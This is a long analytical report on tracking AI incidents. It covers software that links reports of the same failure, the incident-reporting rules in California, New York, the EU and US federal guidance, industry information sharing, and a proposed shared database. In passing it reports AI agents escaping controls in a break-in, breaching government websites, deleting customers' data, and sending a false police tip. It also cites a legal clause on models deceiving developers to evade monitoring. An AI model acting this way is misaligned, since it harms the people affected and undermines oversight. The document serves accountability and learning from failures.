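*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested software that gives editors at the AI Incident Database a ranked list of the incidents that a new report most likely describes. The test used the database as of October 2024, when it held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports.

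The simplest approach is keyword search, which favours texts that share many words, especially rare ones. It can miss related reports when writers choose different words. For example, after a can of bear repellent burst in an Amazon warehouse, one news report blamed an "automated machine" and another blamed a robot.

Text embeddings reduce this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software usually compares two lists by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

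cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If each list had only two numbers, texts with the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96, while texts with the lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of zero.

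Russo and colleagues trained several models on three-quarters of the reports, used an eighth to tune them, and tested them on the remaining 475. Their main measure was Accuracy@K, the share of test reports for which the correct incident was among the first K on the list.

| Method | Correct incident in top 3 | Correct incident in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Keyword search with extra queries written by a language model | 70.4% | 79.0% |
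| Best embedding model, titles only | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Best embedding model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% | 99.0% |

Another measure gives less credit when the correct incident is ranked second or third. The best model's score on this measure implies that it ranked the correct incident first about 94% or 95% of the time.

These scores may overstate how well the software works. Editors presumably write an incident's description after reading the reports about it, so the model may sometimes have matched a report with a description based on that same report.

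The researchers also trained the model in five stages, adding 571 reports at each stage in date order. Top-three accuracy was 92.1% after the first stage, fell to 88.3% at the third, and ended at 95.3%. Although the final stage used about as many training reports as the main test, it scored three points lower, perhaps because its test reports were harder.

A more serious limitation is that every test report belonged to an incident already on file. Editors also receive reports of new incidents. The software would still suggest three earlier incidents for these, and the editor would have to notice that none matched. Russo and colleagues also did not test the software in the editors' daily work, so it is unclear how much time it would save.

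### Deciding whether to make a link

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, tested software that makes this decision automatically. They were building a collection of AI incidents from hundreds of millions of news articles. A language model extracts details such as the people involved, the AI system, the date and the place, and sets aside reports with too few of these details. For each remaining report, the software finds the 150 most similar reports by full text and the 150 most similar by the extracted details. A classifier trained on records from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC then decides which candidates describe the same event.

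The test covered 244,489 pairs of reports. The classifier found 82% of the true links, but only 51% of the links it made were correct. It classified 96.3% of all pairs correctly, compared with about 96.2% for software that never linked any reports.

When Zhang and colleagues grouped reports by following chains of links from one report to the next, the many false links merged more than 260,000 reports into one supposed incident. They therefore add a report to a group only if the classifier links it to every report already there. This limits the damage from a single false link, but a single missed link can split an incident in two. The software produced 476 groups for 351 real incidents, or 36% too many.

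The paper's main score for the groups, 0.895 out of 1, partly hides this problem because it compares each incident with only one group. If the software splits an incident with ten reports into groups of eight and two, the incident still scores 0.89.

The full collection has 54,386 groups. If groups outnumber incidents by the same proportion as in the test, they would represent about 40,000 incidents. But two-thirds of the reports come from a Chinese news dataset, and the classifier was trained on databases that lean towards English-language news, so its error rate may be quite different from the test.

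Allmendinger and colleagues also used a language model when they combined the three main public collections. Their software gathers records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and the model then divides them into incidents. It merges two records that human editors had kept separate only if at least two of three runs support the merge. Its instructions are to keep records apart when the match is uncertain, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This is a sensible rule for detecting repeat failures, though it tends to inflate the total. The researchers compared the model's labels with a person's, but their agreement figures do not cover the grouping, so the error in their count of 9,001 incidents is unknown.

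### How the OECD monitor splits incidents

Software checks whether a new event from Event Registry is already in the OECD's monitor. It uses embeddings to find the ten entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model then decides whether the event belongs with any of them. The OECD's description of this method gives no error rate for the grouping.

The monitor adds articles for only four days, which covers the peak of most news coverage but not later developments. Suppose a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot. Three months later his parents sue the company, and a year after that they settle. Event Registry may deliver the articles about the death, the lawsuit and the settlement as three separate events, with summaries too different for the software to connect, and the monitor would then have three entries for one death.

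*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* also reports a search of the monitor for chatbots and self-harm, which returned eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw count rose almost tenfold, but the cleaned figures were too small to show a trend.

Splitting one incident into several entries distorts a trend only if the average number of entries per incident changes. If every incident produced two entries every year, the totals would be double the true number, but their growth rate would be correct. Entries can increase while the number of incidents stays the same if follow-up coverage grows, for example because more victims sue or newspapers become more interested in chatbots.

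A change of method can have a similar effect. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, until November 2024 the monitor used a classifier that looked for sentences connecting two names, such as Tesla and Autopilot, with an AI incident. The OECD has been reprocessing older entries with the new method, and anyone comparing years before and after the change should check whether that work has finished.

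### Linking by hand

Kumar and colleagues avoided some of these problems in the Agent Incident Registry by having a person review every merge that reduced the 602 candidates to 487 records.

Their rules combine all reports of one event into a single record. A campaign of attacks also gets one record, however many malicious files or victims it involves. If criminals exploit a vulnerability that researchers have already disclosed, the exploitation gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question about whether anyone was harmed.

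Nobody knows how accurate the merges are. One curator decided what to merge, and a second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this was not independent coding, and they report no agreement rate. Measuring agreement on the merges would have required two people to sort the 602 candidates separately and compare their results. The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for AI agents.

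Even with perfect merging, the registry would not measure risk. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. This is not the rate at which agents cause harm, or the share of their failures that do, because many records describe flaws that researchers demonstrated or reported before anyone is known to have suffered harm. In the full registry, 5 of 285 such records involved real harm, compared with 179 of 202 records of attacks and accidents outside research.

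The 24% therefore depends heavily on who publishes. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records. None of those 75 involved real harm, and without them the share rises to 31%. To calculate a failure rate, Kumar and colleagues would need to know how often people used agents, including when nothing went wrong.

### Grouping failures by cause

Software that is good at linking reports of the same incident may be bad at finding repeat failures, because the names, dates and places can all differ. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook causes that a report does not describe.

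The closest work so far is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 4,961 sessions in which people used coding agents. A language model read the sessions that had scored poorly, found a concrete failure in 738 of them, and described the main failure in each and how to prevent it. Two failures counted as the same type if one specific safeguard could detect or prevent both, much like the CVE test for software flaws.

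The number of repeats depended on how the researchers grouped the descriptions. Grouping them by embeddings produced 538 failure types, so about 200 of the 738 failures repeated an earlier type. When a language model applied the safeguard test to the descriptions instead, it produced 451 types and about 287 repeats. These counts don't show which grouping is better. Li and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate how likely an agent is to fail in a way its testers have not yet seen. Their estimates held up with both groupings, but that doesn't show whether engineers would agree with the groups.

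*DeepEdu-F* (2026), a paper on AI agents for Vietnamese education, reports an even higher rate of repetition within one system. The system failed 142 of 500 tasks, and 115 of those failures (81%) resembled a later one, meaning only that the descriptions of the errors and their diagnosed causes had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Tasks from one test set are often alike, so failures with different causes could have similar descriptions.

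Both methods also depend on a person or model having identified the right cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test based on reports of failures in cloud services, found that language models often do not. Many root-cause descriptions have the form "A due to B", and the models tended to repeat A, the visible problem, and miss B. In one case, a model correctly identified that file uploads had failed but attributed this to a generic fault in a server, interface or database. The actual cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers. Software that grouped incidents by such guesses would mostly group them by symptom.

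None of these studies measured how many reports of the same failure software can link across organisations, or how many of its links are false. No other published study appears to have measured this.

### The test that is missing

To measure how well incident reports can be linked, researchers would need incidents from several organisations whose causes are already established. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) offers a possible starting point. Two researchers independently coded 150 incidents with documented root causes from open-source projects and companies, and the codes were then combined into 23 failure modes. Some modes, such as an endless loop of retries, may be specific enough to suggest a fix, but others, such as "hallucination under noisy context", probably cover several different failures.

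At least two engineers should then judge pairs of incidents without seeing each other's answers or the software's. They could ask whether one fix would have prevented both incidents, and test this for some pairs by replaying the incidents with the fix in place. If the engineers often disagree, the definition of a failure type needs to be revised before anyone concludes that the software is at fault.

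The test should include pairs that look alike but have different causes, such as the retailer's deletion and one by an agent that somebody had told to reset its tables. It should also include pairs with the same cause but almost no shared wording, and failures with no earlier match. The software should receive only the reports filed at the time, because a later investigation may identify the cause and make the link obvious. It would process them in date order and return either an earlier incident or "no match".

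The researchers should test the software on a collection large enough to resemble a real database, and report what share of the true links it found and what share of its suggestions were wrong. If it found 70% of 200 true repeats, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Public sources may not supply that many true repeats. Kumar and colleagues, for example, could not establish the agent's tool access for any of their 487 records.

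## Who receives AI incident reports and what keeps them apart

Some of the details missing from public collections reach governments, which can require companies to supply them. By December 2026, California and the European Union required certain AI developers to report incidents, and New York and Illinois were about to do the same. But each authority runs its own channel, keeps most reports confidential and requires reports only of the most serious events. In the invented case, probably no company would have had to report either deletion to any of these authorities.

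### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", and the law defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
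- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law uses this term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

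Only the last kind can happen before anybody comes to harm. The main channels compare as follows:

| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, the police or another suitable authority | State officials, legislators and the federal government |
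| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Annual report by the state |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market regulator in the country where it happened | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | No routine sharing with other developers |
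| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary | Three federal agencies and the affected parties | The public, if the company publishes |

California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require a field for the model version. The public can also use the form. Reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must send the governor and legislature an anonymous, aggregated summary each year. Another developer might learn from the summary how many incidents there were, but not whether one resembled its own.

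The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 also covered some cases in which a model acted on its own and harmed nobody, if they clearly showed a higher risk of critical harm. Legislators later replaced it with text close to California's. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois' SB 315 also sets a 72-hour limit and uses nearly the same definition. It adds that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition. California's reading of the definition may therefore influence two other states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) predicts that California's choices will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

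The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must report these incidents. A deployer that discovers one must immediately tell both the provider and the authorities. This is the only rule in the table that gives deployers a legal duty. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

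Older laws add more recipients. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that companies listed on US stock markets must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 US states also have laws on notifying people whose personal data has leaked. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no personal data leaked and no investors or consumers were harmed.

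One serious incident could produce separate reports in California, New York and the EU, each with its own deadline and case number. Officials would first have to link those reports, using confidential files, to avoid counting the incident three times.

### The Hugging Face break-in

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

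The California officials' answer fits the text of the law. Without death, injury or catastrophic damage, only the deception clause could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but somebody would have to show that they did it by deceiving OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, since it caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

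Neither system would have warned Anthropic, which began searching its own tests because OpenAI made the break-in public. As GovAI points out, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they have learned.

Stricter deadlines would do little to speed up reports of incidents that nobody has noticed, because the time limit usually starts at discovery. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Even a 24-hour limit would have left about two months between the tip and the report.

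Companies must also know whom to tell. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government website containing Medicare statistics, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines so short that companies guess at the cause. A quick first report followed by a fuller one would avoid both the delay and the guesswork, provided the authority links the two reports.

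### Federal guidance and plans

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. NIST develops technical standards, NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect the country's computer systems. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A control near-miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Neither definition requires harm to anyone outside the company.

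This is better suited than the state laws to linking reports of the same failure, because it concerns what the agent did and on whose instructions. The deletion at the retailer would probably count as a control incident. It would not count if the retailer had told the agent to reset its live tables, or if an attacker had planted the instruction, even though the retailer would have lost the same orders.

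The guidance also recommends that organisations create a channel for outsiders to report control incidents. Through such a channel, the two software firms' complaints might have reached the same team at the developer instead of going to billing and a feedback queue. But the guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it "may also apply to deployers". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

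The White House is planning another channel, through which AI companies would report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to design it. In October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that it would not tolerate delayed notification. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after a practice form failed to load. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had adopted its charter. The adoption started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force did not discuss new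 laws or rules at its first meeting.

Congress has competing proposals. According to McGregor, H.R. 9333, introduced in the House in June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard", "failure mode" and "safety incident", start with voluntary measures and create a path to federal reporting. The FRONTIER Act would combine incident reporting with independent audits. It would also override state law on three specific functions, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Common definitions would make reports easier to compare, but a federal law that replaced state reporting rules with weaker ones could reduce coverage.

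CISA revised its reporting form for ordinary cyber incidents in November, partly to help analysts spot related attacks, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*. The form now draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so two victims can describe the same method in the same terms. AI reporting has no equally established list of the ways agents go wrong. Coverage remains a problem even in cybersecurity. A rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents, based on a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

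### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Some information passes directly between developers. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share it. The companies taking part in the first stage are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
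- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, such as a particular group of attackers;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to act autonomously.

Recipients can use the information only for specified safety and security purposes, which include testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not say how many items members had shared or what they had fixed, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the agreement has been. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had earlier said that the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear.

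Deployers as a group do not take part. Microsoft and Amazon sell products that use AI, but neither the two small software firms in the invented case nor an evaluator such as Irregular would have access. The categories cover flaws, threats and capabilities, so an ordinary accident may not fit any of them. When Irregular's tests went wrong for three of the Forum's members in 2026, it was Irregular that warned OpenAI.

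The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments. It says it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting and wants to keep its own information sharing separate from it. It argues that companies will share less if telling one another about a problem can trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. That is probably true, but if the systems are separate, a regulator may investigate a failure that six companies already understand.

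### Why companies withhold reports

Companies have four main reasons for keeping detailed reports to themselves, and each has at least one proposed remedy.

The first concern is lawsuits. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and an injured person's lawyer wants the same information. McGregor argues that this discourages the companies that best understand AI failures from documenting them. The concern has some basis. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

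McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could help a company avoid repeating its own mistakes. But legal privilege protects only confidential advice from lawyers, not the underlying facts, and a company generally loses it by showing the advice to outsiders. Relying on privilege would therefore give companies another reason not to share with one another.

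A safe harbour, or legal protection for those who report, could make sharing less risky. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one for companies in a reporting scheme, with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI recommends a pilot. In November the White House task force reportedly advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. This claim comes from Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page on a software vendor's website, and is weak evidence by itself. Advice to federal agencies also would not stop private lawsuits, McGregor's main concern.

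Reporting might also help a company in court. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argues that a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that reporting could invite litigation. Both can be right, because a report supports the company's defence if a prompt fix followed but helps the person suing if the company ignored it.

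Companies may also worry that reporting helps their rivals. A detailed account of a failure can reveal how a company trains its models, and a competitor that reports nothing may look safer. Confidential filing and the Forum's restrictions on use address the worry about revealing training methods. To address the worry about silent competitors, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned jointly by frontier developers. Members would review one another's incidents, and each would want the others' failures examined because its own money would be at stake. McGregor adds in the Bloomberg Government article that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible.

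A third risk is that details may help attackers. If a company publishes the exact flaw that let an agent escape, somebody may exploit it before others have fixed it. Cybersecurity specialists have long told the supplier first and published later to reduce this risk. They also mark documents to show how widely recipients may share them. The October guidance is marked "TLP:CLEAR", which allows unrestricted sharing, while "TLP:RED" limits a document to named recipients. Many lessons from AI incidents need no secrecy, such as advice to keep live passwords away from coding agents, which would help an attacker very little.

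This experience is part of McGregor's case for governments to begin with AI security incidents. Governments already know how to collect information about vulnerabilities, and powerful companies are less likely to oppose that than a public record of harm. He wants these collections to be explicitly labelled "security" and to broaden once governments have the capacity. This plan is politically realistic, but a narrow definition of security would exclude many repeat failures. Nobody attacked the retailer's agent, for example, so the deletion might not be recorded until the collections broaden.

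Finally, company lawyers worry about competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other and agree on. If six developers learn that one evaluator's tests are unsafe, each can decide alone to stop using that evaluator, but an agreement among all six could be an illegal boycott. Telling competitors that a fault will delay a new model might also reveal commercial plans. The Forum says it has built legal and technical arrangements to comply with competition law, and its narrow categories help. Legislators can go further. In 2015, Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information for security purposes from antitrust law, originally for ten years. Companies could also send reports to a neutral body that passes on only the technical lesson.

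### What aviation's reporting system protects

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

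The US aviation regulator, the FAA, started a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral recipient. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. Expert analysts read the reports, sometimes phone the reporter, and combine reports of the same event into one record. NASA removes identifying details before putting records in its public database. It also sends alerts about hazards to people who can fix them.

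The system gives reporters two legal protections. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will still waive a fine or licence suspension for someone who reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the waiver excludes crimes, accidents, cases of incompetence, and anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that a violation occurred.

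These protections are for individuals, and they don't stop an injured passenger from suing an airline. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can calculate from the database how often a type of error happens. Removing names also means that later investigators cannot go back to the reporter with questions or tell whether two similar reports came from the same airline.

An AI reporting system would need a different incentive from the FAA's waiver of penalties, because AI engineers have no licences to lose and their employers mainly fear lawsuits. Keeping reports anonymous would also be harder, because few companies build frontier models and the details of an unusual test may identify one of them. A neutral recipient could still be valuable. An engineer at an evaluator who saw two customers' models fail in the same way could report the pattern without naming either customer. This would work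 only if the evaluator's contracts allowed it or the law overrode them.

### Whether legal protection would hurt victims

The strongest argument against legal shields is that they can deny injured people the evidence they need. If the dental clinics sued the developer, they would want to show that it had received a complaint about a similar deletion 19 days earlier and failed to act. If the law made every record of the retailer's case secret, the clinics might be unable to prove that the developer had been warned.

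When a company files a report under CIRCIA, nobody can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit, demand it in discovery, or sue the company merely for filing it. This protection covers only the report and material written solely to prepare it, so logs, emails and customer complaints remain open to discovery.

A similar rule for AI would let the clinics demand the developer's records of the retailer's deletion. But they would first have to suspect an earlier case, and the report revealing it would be secret. A shield therefore most harms victims of repeat failures, who need to learn about somebody else's incident. Publishing a short, anonymous notice of each confirmed failure type would reduce the problem, since the clinics could then ask whether the developer had received the notice and what it did next.

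Protection could also depend on the company's conduct. GovAI combines its proposed safe harbour with requirements to preserve specified data, plan fixes for failures, accept follow-up checks and ensure that the industry learns the lessons. It also recommends independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. These conditions make the company's protection fairer because victims and the public get something in return. Without these conditions, a company could file a report, change nothing and have an easier time in court after the next incident.

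### Reporting beyond frontier developers

Three of GovAI's other recommendations would help to detect repeats. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, as several of the 2026 incidents were. It also wants more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to whoever runs it. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary, and worries that too many minor reports could hide the important ones.

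Even with these changes, frontier developers would see only part of the problem. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot observe many incidents involving those models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, because the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to these.

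Evaluators are another gap in incident reporting. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI both published accounts of the agents that probed Epoch AI's website, although no regulator required them to. Neely (2026) suggests in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that each was open because it knew the other would publish. This pressure doesn't exist when one party hasn't noticed the incident, as with the two organisations that learned from Anthropic that Claude had been in their systems.

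The main objection to wider reporting is that it would burden many small companies and produce little useful information. Thierer prefers to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes mandatory reports for certain incidents, voluntary reports for others, and a simple way for the public to report incidents. Jeanmarie suggests a similar division, in which reports of near misses and operational failures would be voluntary.

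That would spare small firms a legal duty, but it would also make reporting the retailer's case voluntary, and in the United States voluntary reporting left most murders and rapes out of the FBI's database. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which matters especially for a firm with few staff and no lawyer. Reports from deployers may help detect repeat failures more than longer reports from frontier developers would, because deployers hold the command logs and know what the agent had permission to do. A reasonable first step would be to require deployers to report when their agents destroy or expose other people's data, and to leave reporting of near misses voluntary until officials know how many reports they can read.

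## How a shared AI incident database could work

The following design is inferred from how other databases have worked, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The evidence is fairly good on what makes organisations file reports and on how software finds reports of the same event. There is little evidence on how to link different incidents with the same cause, so for that part of the design, people check the links that the software suggests.

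Two publications provide much of the groundwork for a shared database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim completed at the American research organisation RAND, examines reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 questions that the OECD hopes incident reports in every country will share.

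### Purpose and operator

Wei and Heim found that few systems try to both learn from incidents and hold companies accountable, because the two aims need different rules. A company that expects a fine is unlikely to report an incident voluntarily. A database for detecting repeats should therefore focus on learning and leave punishment to regulators, who have their own channels.

A shared database also needs an operator with no power to punish, like NASA in aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, and they have been more willing to join its investigations because taking part gives them access to the findings.

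But a neutral operator does not guarantee that organisations will join. NASA runs a similar confidential system for American railways, and only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Some of the 23 left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's success would carry over to AI, where developers compete hard and are reluctant to share technical details. The design therefore gives searches and alerts only to organisations that file reports, and relies on legal reporting duties for the most serious incidents.

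Most reports should come from deployers. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues add in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many AI risks depend on context and may appear only after deployment.

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for a similar system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), it would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, identify recurring failures of safeguards and recommend remedies. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would file a first report within four business days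 and an update on their fixes within 90 days. They would have to report an incident even if the agent believed its target was simulated, as Claude did in Irregular's tests.

SAFE offers no legal protection to companies that report incidents. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists the SAFE draft as open for comment, so its terms may change.

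### One report from filing to appeal

Suppose both software firms in the invented case are members. The retailer's firm has already reported its deletion, and the clinics' firm now reports its own. It answers eight questions and attaches the agent's log:

| Question | Status in the OECD framework | Main use in linking |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Compulsory | Comparing mechanisms |
| When did it happen? | Optional | Finding reports of the same incident |
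| What ticket or case numbers does it have elsewhere? | No such question | Finding reports of the same incident |
| Which product and model version did you use? | Optional | Finding incidents with the same model |
| Which other suppliers were involved? | No such question | Finding incidents with the same supplier |
| What could the agent reach and change? | Optional question on autonomy only | Comparing mechanisms |
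| What harm has it done, and is it continuing? | Severity and type of harm compulsory | Deciding what to review first |
| How can someone reproduce it? | Optional | Testing a suspected link |

The OECD's reporting format has 29 questions, but only seven are compulsory: the title, the description, the AI system's part in the incident, the person reporting, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. A valid report could therefore leave out the details analysts most need for linking, which are the date, the country, the model version and the companies involved. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting schemes to make more questions compulsory, so the database could do this and still use the OECD's format. *When it comes to AI incidents* says that two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, are considering building on the format, but warns that the format lacks information that security specialists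 need.

A compulsory question should still accept "unknown" as an answer, since a guess can cause a false link. Sidhu and colleagues mention asking reporters to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The database's form could build on existing software. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting AI flaws and incidents that has a working demo.

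The firm describes what happened in its own words, and a trained analyst codes the mechanism from the log, because untrained people code the same event so differently. Ezell and colleagues list five problems with an agent's tools that could serve as codes:

- the tool was unavailable;
- the agent had more access than the task required;
- the tool did not work properly;
- the agent could not see the tool's errors;
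- the tool had a security flaw.

The clinics' agent had too much access. Before sending the log, the firm removes the password the agent used. The analyst needs to know that it was an administrator's password, but doesn't need the password itself.

The report immediately gets a permanent number that doesn't identify the company or the cause. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, describes disagreement over how far technology or human factors had caused the Boeing disasters in one of the database's first entries. Such disputes are a good reason to keep the cause out of the number. The clinics' firm quotes the number when it complains to the model's developer, which can use it in any report it files.

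Next, software runs two searches. The first looks for other reports of the clinics' deletion by comparing dates, organisations, ticket numbers and wording. The second looks for earlier incidents of the same type by comparing descriptions, codes, models and suppliers, ignoring names, dates and places. Each search returns up to ten candidates, or none if nothing is similar enough. Russo and colleagues' results suggest that ten are plenty for finding an incident already on file, but ten is a guess for finding a shared cause, and the operator should revise it with experience. The retailer's report appears among the candidates because an analyst gave it the same codes, even though its heading was "permissions misconfigured".

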